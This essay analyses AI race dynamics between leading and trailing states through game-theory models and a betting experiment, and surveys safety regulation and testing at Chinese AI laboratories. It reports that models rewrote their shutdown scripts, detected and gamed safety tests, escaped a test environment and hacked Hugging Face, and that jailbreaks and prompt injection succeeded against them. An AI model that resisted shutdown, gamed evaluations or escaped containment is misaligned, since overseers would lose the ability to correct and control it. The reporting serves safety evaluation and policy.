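*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that learn about a technology over time and decide whether to deploy it now or wait until they know how to reduce the risks. In the model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A follower that is highly hostile and closer to the leader in capability will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the risk to everyone falls if the follower catches up.

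A single decision with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A follower that waits has some chance of winning safely later, and otherwise the leader wins safely. If the follower deploys now, its chance of winning rises by *g*, but it causes a disaster with probability *d*. Using the same values for victory, defeat and disaster as before, deploying now pays if

*g* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the extra chance of winning times the benefit of winning instead of losing. The right side is the chance of disaster times how much worse a disaster is than losing. The follower therefore gambles when its enmity is above *d* / (*d* + *g*).

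| Follower's position | What it can deploy now | Chance of disaster | Extra chance of winning | Enmity above which it deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | A poorly understood version | 20% | 2 points | 0.91 |
| Close behind | A poorly understood version | 20% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Level with the leader | A better understood version | 5% | 10 points | 0.33 |

At an enmity of 0.4, the follower deploys only if it catches up, so catching up raises the risk from zero to 5%. At 0.6, it also deploys when it is close behind, at a risk of 20%. Catching up lowers that risk to 5%, because the follower then knows how to build a safer version and has a decent chance of winning with it. A follower that is far behind waits in both cases, since a reckless deployment would hardly improve its chances of winning.

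In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a narrower gap never makes the race safer. Each team's capability is fixed, and a team learns nothing about safety by catching up. Whether a real AI laboratory learns about safety probably depends on how it catches up. A laboratory that closes the gap through its own research is likely to find out why its models fail, while one that relies on distillation may copy abilities without learning how the leader tested or controlled them.

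A large gamble requires high enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the table, a government that accepts a 20% chance of disaster for a 20-point better chance of winning must think a rival's victory is at least half as bad as the disaster. Few governments would think that if the disaster were human extinction. But officials who don't believe the warnings may gamble with much less enmity. If they think the chance of disaster is 2% when it is really 20%, the follower that is close behind deploys at any enmity above 0.09.

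### How safer technology can invite bolder use

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. The follower in the table that is close behind, with an enmity of 0.4, waits because the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers halve that chance to 10% and publish their method, the enmity needed for deployment falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The follower then deploys, and the actual risk rises from zero to 10%.

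The same discovery would reduce the risk if the follower's enmity were 0.6, because the follower would already be deploying the technology, so halving the danger would halve the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly concludes that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the idea to a breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance. In this scenario, every company and government learns the method. Each can then build the same system more safely, but may also decide that a more powerful system has become safe enough to use.

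Partial progress is worrying for this reason, but that doesn't justify doing less safety research. In the example, further work that cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% would remove most of the added risk. The models also count only the disaster and leave out the technology's benefits. The effect depends on states holding back at first because of the danger, so a laboratory that was going to release its next AI model anyway has less room to increase the risk it takes.

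### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know where it stands is more reluctant to cut corners because it can't tell whether doing so will help.

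This result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a team whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)),

where *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a better score produces victory. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large chance of winning.

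Luck also changes how information affects risk. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Under private knowledge, a state that knows it is weak but does not know how strong its rival is may take risks in a race it has little chance of winning.

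Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged that belief. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. So a state can behave like a follower because it wrongly believes it is one. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to race, which the paper attributes to public knowledge of how far behind they were.

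These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it. The United States responded to Khrushchev by building a larger arsenal, which is different from engineering weapons carelessly. Argentina and Brazil had other reasons for restraint, including better relations with each other after military rule ended in both.

Another extension matters more for AI. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but trailing laboratories release AI models too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the danger as well, total risk rises. Each side still bears the full slowdown from its own precautions, but those precautions now prevent only part of the danger. The likely loser also tends to be less careful.

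### Whether danger itself slows a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a very dangerous technology can lead two competing firms to slow down. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full sprint. If the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and both can settle at the pace that safety research allows. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

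In this model, faster progress in safety research encourages firms to show restraint, the opposite of risk compensation. They can advance quickly within the safe range, so they have less to gain from going beyond it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that both sides will race if a disaster would hurt each of them just as much whoever caused it. Investors normally delay a project that could fail badly because they would bear the loss. But when a state would suffer just as much from a disaster its rival caused, the paper argues, fear of disaster gives it no reason to let the rival go first, so the fear of losing leads it to race.

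The disagreement seems to depend on what each side expects the other to do. A state that thinks its rival will go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back, and it also loses the race. If the rival is staying within safe limits, going beyond them creates a new danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower could move as fast as possible without adding any risk until it took the lead. That assumption is hard to accept for AI, since a second-best model with weak safeguards can also do harm.

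### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

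Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

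Even in the 90% group, a few Unsafe moves could raise a player's expected score substantially. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move would win by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback. That would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for each player if both always played Safe. Playing Unsafe in all nine rounds would earn only about 12. The design therefore rewarded being slightly less careful than the other player and punished constant recklessness.

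Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards the rates were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, and it did not. In the 10% group, which they added after seeing early results, people played Unsafe 64% of the time.

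The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. After adjusting for each player's first move, the analysis found that when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 34%. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Without the adjustment, the increase was about 27% and the *p*-value was 0.113, so chance could easily explain it.

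The estimated effect reversed when the player's own last move was Unsafe, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that gave position the same effect in every situation also weakly suggested this pattern. One reason may be that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who often choose Unsafe tend to be in front. This can hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Adjusting for the first move corrects part of this problem, but probably not all.

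The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (*p* ≤ 0.002). But in the preregistered analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect of the rival's move was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). The player's own last move mattered more in that analysis, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

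The title overstates these results. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the associations do not show that one move caused the next. The players also started level, so anyone who fell behind had been more careful than the other player, whereas a lagging power may start behind because it has fewer chips. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test whether people would endanger everyone else to win. In earlier experiments with contests, however, people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning. Together, the evidence makes it plausible that falling behind encourages risk-taking, but gives no reliable estimate of how much.

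### What this implies for a state some months behind

Knowing that a state is eight months behind is not enough to predict how careful it will be. The most worrying follower is close enough to win only if it skimps on safety, and believes that losing would be almost as bad as an AI disaster. A state that is further behind or less afraid of losing has more reason to wait, to concentrate on using AI well, or to copy what the leader has already made safe.

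The time a laboratory can save by cutting corners therefore matters as much as the lag. The commentator scaling01 guessed that more thorough safety testing hides about a month of the American lead. A Chinese laboratory that was eight months behind and saved one month by skipping its tests would still be seven months behind. A shortage of chips limits the gain further, because skipping a test frees only the computing power that the test would have used. However, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on one index in July 2026. At that distance, a month saved on testing could look decisive, though managers who trusted an index that showed a larger lag could conclude otherwise.

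Other shortcuts might save more time, such as letting AI agents run a laboratory's research with little supervision or training a model in ways that make its reasoning harder to check. If these methods sped up research substantially, even a follower far behind could have a reason to take the risk. None of the models estimates how much time these shortcuts would save, though the amount could change their predictions for AI more than the size of the lag does.

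Enmity depends on the prize as well as on how hostile the two countries are. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that bitter rivals would be unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. Chinese officials who mainly want AI in factories and hospitals can tolerate second place in the rankings. If they became convinced that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would dominate the others, they could become much more willing to take risks, even if the lag stayed the same.

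If the experiment is any guide, a follower is more likely to drop precautions after seeing the leader do so than because it has fallen behind. An American company that released a model without its usual tests might therefore weaken the case for testing inside Chinese laboratories.

### Institutions, several rivals and learning from accidents

Most of these models treat a state as one person who weighs every consequence. But at the R-16 launch pad, the people who understood the danger could not overrule the people who set the deadline. A state can therefore take more risk than its leaders would knowingly accept. It can also take less if a regulator can delay a launch that its promoters want.

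*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. The paper also finds that a cautious public developer could improve the outcome in some circumstances, so state involvement need not make a race more reckless.

Adding rivals usually raises the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, public information and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. More rivals can lower the chance when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because weak teams then take the greatest risks and are less likely to win against many rivals.

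The leader in this model responds only to the team in second place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's closest rivals, so they would have reason to hurry even if every Chinese lab stopped work. Similarly, Moonshot may worry more about DeepSeek than about any American company, and may cut its testing to win customers or funding in China.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of competition in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Slowing down alone achieves far less, because the other laboratories slow only part of the way. The 75%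 is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers. Agreements can also change these incentives. In *The IAEA Solution*, a follower gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's knowledge of others.

In most of these models, a disaster ends the race or destroys what the players were competing for, so nobody can learn from it. Real technologies also have smaller accidents, and governments can learn from those that happen elsewhere, as China did when it paused nuclear approvals after Fukushima. A follower in AI could likewise avoid a training method that had made an American model deceptive, and American laboratories could learn from a Chinese failure. Such learning could make being second safer than it is in the models, provided that laboratories tell others about their failures.

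## Safety work inside trailing laboratories

Chinese developers must test a chatbot before offering it to the public, but the required tests mainly cover forbidden content. Work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control is largely voluntary, and some of the most substantial examples from a leading Chinese laboratory date from the last weeks of 2026.

### What the law requires before launch

Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard the following year, sets the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and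 at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which stops a company from passing by blocking every mention of politics.

These thresholds make some sense for political content, where officials care about what most users see most of the time. They are a poor fit for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

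The 2024 standard advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for these behaviors. The filing rules also cover only public services, so a company can train a powerful model and let it do research internally without filing anything, even though loss of control could start during that internal use.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They said chemical and biological misuse received much less attention. Developers hardly mentioned loss of control among their priorities.

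China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The objection is serious, but it concerns a different harm, censorship. Some censorship methods also protect against misuse. A company that has built filters and trained its model to refuse political questions can use the same methods for questions about nerve agents, but they do little about a model that resists being switched off.

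### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have acknowledged in writing since September 2024 that AI might escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes two safety frameworks issued under the internet regulator. The first said it could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second, in September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

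In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over what an agent decides on its own. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more familiar ones such as poisoned training data.

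A laboratory can read all this as a sign of what officials may later enforce, but for now the duties are general. The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, is binding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the law gained a clause on AI, but the clause sets no requirement as specific as the filing test's 95% refusal rate. Managers with limited time will usually attend first to the filing test, because it can block a launch.

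The official emphasis may be shifting. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, that the regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI combined with biology. A third version of the framework appeared the same month.

### Promises and state testers

Most Chinese companies did not join the main international promise on frontier safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish how they would test for severe risks and what they would do about them, and four more joined later. Z.ai was among the original signatories, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were not. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, none of them Chinese.

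Chinese companies have been more willing to sign safety commitments at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, pledged through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, to set up safety teams and test their models by attacking them. Thirteen companies signed another set of commitments, on AI agents, in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Signing takes little effort, and neither set included a public way to check whether the companies complied.

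The government also runs its own tests through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT started a safety benchmark in 2024 and expanded it in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their products for assessment, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results.

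Testing has so far covered only part of the benchmark. The results CAICT published in 2025 dealt only with hallucinations (confident false statements) and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 were for agents running on phones and similar devices, which rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories it announced for the first half of the year still left out much of the new list. CAICT has also usually withheld the names of the models it tested, so a poor result does little harm to a company's reputation with its customers.

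Officials' priorities may explain the delay. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2026 the authorities began work on another benchmark, whose subjects included data leaks and hallucinations (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

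Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute, takes the extreme risks more seriously. In 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia that sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model as usual and monitor it. Between the lines, it must add protections and restrict access. Above the red line, it must suspend deployment or even development. When the laboratory tested models against the framework that year, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

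The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the country's main standards body in this field, so the scheme could eventually influence official rules. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also develops frontier models, which gives it the skills to test them but makes it a competitor of the companies it would judge.

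### DeepSeek's rule for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that lets part of the company stop a release. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four dangers the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and puts the new model in one of three tiers.

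| Tier | Ability in one area of danger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin below the red line |

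The committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, legal and product. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who release it, and that the policy refers to red lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek must also test a model without the filters used in its online service, because those filters stay on DeepSeek's servers when someone downloads the weights.

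The lower tiers depend on what other companies have published. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has one that scores 65. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish it. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 without having become any safer. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a criminal could download Moonshot's model instead. But if every laboratory reasoned this way, each could publish more capable models whenever the boldest one did, and only the one in front would need a red-line analysis.

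A trailing laboratory will therefore often escape the strictest checks. The latest DeepSeek model that Concordia tested was weaker than the best open-weight models in every risk area, so it would probably have qualified for L1 in all of them.

Even in its upper tiers, DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

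### What outside testers have found

The most detailed public test of a recent Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia compared the August version with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model with and without external guardrails, which are filters on its inputs and outputs.

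The August version could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. Its safety had improved substantially since April, and with guardrails it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The model's safeguards were much weaker against determined attackers. When testers adapted their jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of danger. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without guardrails gets the weaker protection.

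In the loss-of-control tests, the model showed limited ability to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These figures are hard to interpret because Concordia often saw signs that the model had detected it was being tested. A model that treats a scenario as fictional might behave better than usual, or it might act out the plot.

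Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had also found that Kimi K2.6 and an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised safety tests. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the American level within a few months. A follower that catches up in ability also takes on the leader's difficulty in measuring safety.

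For its first regular monitoring report, covering the third quarter of 2025, Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods on each model. Only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On a test of honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning of loss of control, four models scored above 80 and 30% of models scored below 50.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Misuse safeguards probably improved more partly because refusal is easier to teach. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous questions and train a model to decline them, but it is much less clear what training would make a model reliably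 accept being shut down. The platform also monitors American models, so the stagnation is not evidence about Chinese laboratories alone.

In September 2025, American government testers at CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, twelve times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. These results can't be compared with Concordia's to measure progress, because the attacks and scoring differ. Concordia's own comparison of the April and August models is better evidence that DeepSeek has improved.

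### Whether scarce chips squeeze out testing

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. The argument is plausible, but they had a motive for making it, since export controls and blacklists were their main grievance with Washington. They also gave no figures for how much testing had been lost.

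A rough calculation suggests that basic testing is cheap. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from, while running one takes about two for each token it processes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Suppose a safety evaluation has 10,000 tasks and uses a million tokens on each, or 10 billion in all. Its computing cost as a share of the training run is

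(2 × 10 billion) / (6 × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 0.02%.

Chips run these tests less efficiently than they train models, so the true share might be ten times higher, or 0.2%. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, and 0.2% of that is only about $11,000. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why a laboratory would skip such tests.

Safety research needs far more computing power than routine tests for misuse. To find out why a model rewrites its shutdown script, researchers may have to train many versions of it on different data, and testing agents on tasks that last for days uses much more computing power than asking a model questions. When computing power is scarce, engineers also have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. A shortage of computing power therefore probably limits research into loss of control more than it limits routine tests for misuse.

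Comparing companies also provides evidence against a shortage of chips as the main explanation for weak safety work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to France's Mistral and to the American company xAI, which has far more hardware than DeepSeek. DeepSeek, one of the Chinese developers with the least computing power, later commissioned an unusually thorough outside assessment. Managers decide how to use the chips they have, so more chips would not necessarily lead to more testing.

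### Whether copying leaves the safeguards behind

Distillation could let a follower acquire a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. A developer that wants to copy coding skill will collect good code and has no use for refusals. It also can't copy the filters that run on the leader's servers.

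Experiments on smaller models support part of this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started with Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Without trying to make it dangerous, they trained it further on Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The model fully complied with 0.3% of 330 harmful instructions before the extra training and 16.1% afterwards.

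*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a model closer to the present case, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1. This version was less safe than the original Llama 3.3. However, R1 had weak safeguards, so a version distilled from a model with stronger safeguards might have been safer.

The damage is easy to repair, at least in part. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred examples of safe answers, about 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer. A laboratory that distils can therefore restore basic refusals if it wants to. Making a model resistant to skilled attackers takes more work. The large drop in DeepSeek's scores under adaptive jailbreaks is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that distillation was the cause.

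To find out whether distillation weakens safeguards, testers would have to compare two frontier models that differ only in how much their makers distilled, and developers don't release such pairs. For now, publishing weights is the better-documented way for safeguards to disappear, since Concordia tested the same model with and without its guardrails. Safeguards would disappear this way even if the laboratory had never copied anyone.

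### Borrowed methods and other people's accidents

A follower can also copy the leader's safety work, much of which is public. Companies began publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, and METR's list of twelve companies with such policies includes two from countries that trail in AI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

DeepSeek's policy is the clearest example of Chinese borrowing. The four dangers it lists closely match those listed for assessment in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its red lines come from a Chinese framework that resembles earlier American ones. Concordia acts as a go-between. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia delegation had briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October.

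Safety policies have spread more slowly than capabilities. The Shanghai framework came 22 months after the first American policy and DeepSeek's came 39 months after, while Chinese models have trailed by seven or eight months on average. A laboratory has much less to gain from copying a rule that might delay its own release than from quickly copying a coding skill that attracts customers.

Laboratories that borrow safety methods also inherit their weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the standard approach as defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Even so, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A laboratory that publishes its models' weights gives up some of these layers. American companies developed much of their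 safety practice for models they keep on their own servers. DeepSeek therefore had to adapt it, which is partly why its policy requires separate approval for open weights.

Chinese authorities have reacted quickly to problems with foreign technology. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and in March the national cyber-emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely. These agencies had experience with ordinary software flaws, so OpenClaw was probably easier for them to handle than a model that deceives its developers would be.

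Both Chinese and American frontier models have been involved in accidents. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August 2026, the month after escaped OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Restrictions on models can also hinder security work. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful.

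Some Chinese laboratories became more cautious that autumn. Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages by early September, and Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking by late October, according to Wagner and Lindblad. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the summer's incidents, but the government was also preparing new export controls on AI, so the companies may have been anticipating regulators.

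### Compliance or independent effort

Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The public record up to July 2026 largely supports this. Few model releases came with published safety results, and developers told Graylin that they already found the rules burdensome. DeepSeek's failing grade is weaker evidence, because the seven reviewers graded companies largely on what they had made public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not answered the index's survey.

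Safety research outside the companies has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety. Concordia, which published a new edition in July 2026, counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A rise this large makes it hard to argue that Chinese researchers care only about censorship, although AI research of every kind has expanded and single months can be unusual. Most of the research groups are at universities, however, and a professor who discovers that a type of model resists shutdown may have no say over when Moonshot releases its next one.

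Signs of safety work inside the companies are more recent. Wagner and Lindblad reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and DeepSeek has been working on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. DeepSeek's outside assessment and release policy followed in the next two months, while Chinese models were slipping further behind on the main public ranking. The pessimistic account would have predicted less care during that period.

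DeepSeek may be complying with foreign rules. The European Union can now enforce its obligations on the most capable general-purpose models, and the title of DeepSeek's policy uses the European term "systemic risk". If DeepSeek wanted access to European customers, then a follower's need for foreign markets can improve its safety practice even when its own government asks for little. This motive would give DeepSeek less reason to be careful with a model it used only internally.

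The clearest recent examples of delays that set a developer back come from American companies. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, 刘 reported. The nearest recent Chinese equivalent is Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which probably set the company back far less than a two-month training delay would have.

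## What a trailing power discloses and what it keeps secret

Anyone can download most of DeepSeek's models, but until late 2026 the company published little about how it had tested them for dangerous behaviour. A developer can disclose four things: a model's weights, its technical methods, its safety test results, and incidents where something went wrong. Publishing weights and methods attracts customers and helps other engineers, but safety results and incident reports can give regulators a reason to delay a release, so a developer in a hurry has less to gain from publishing them.

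Chinese laboratories have mostly published weights and methods and kept quiet about safety results and incidents. The leading American companies do nearly the opposite.

| What a developer can publish | Leading Chinese laboratories | Leading American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often, including many flagship models | Rarely for their best models |
| Technical methods | Detailed papers on training, much less on data | Few details |
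| Safety results | Seldom at launch | Usually a long report at launch |
| Incidents | Mainly to officials | Some to the public, though outsiders sometimes report them first |

DeepSeek's R1 followed the Chinese pattern. In January 2025 the company published the weights and a paper on its training method, which rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Other laboratories soon copied the method. DeepSeek published detailed safety results only in September, in a supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, after reviewers had asked for more on safety. By then people had downloaded R1 almost 11 million times.

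### Why a follower gives its models away

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces China's shift toward open weights to two shocks in late 2022. In October the United States restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories caught up at first by building on models that the American company Meta had published.

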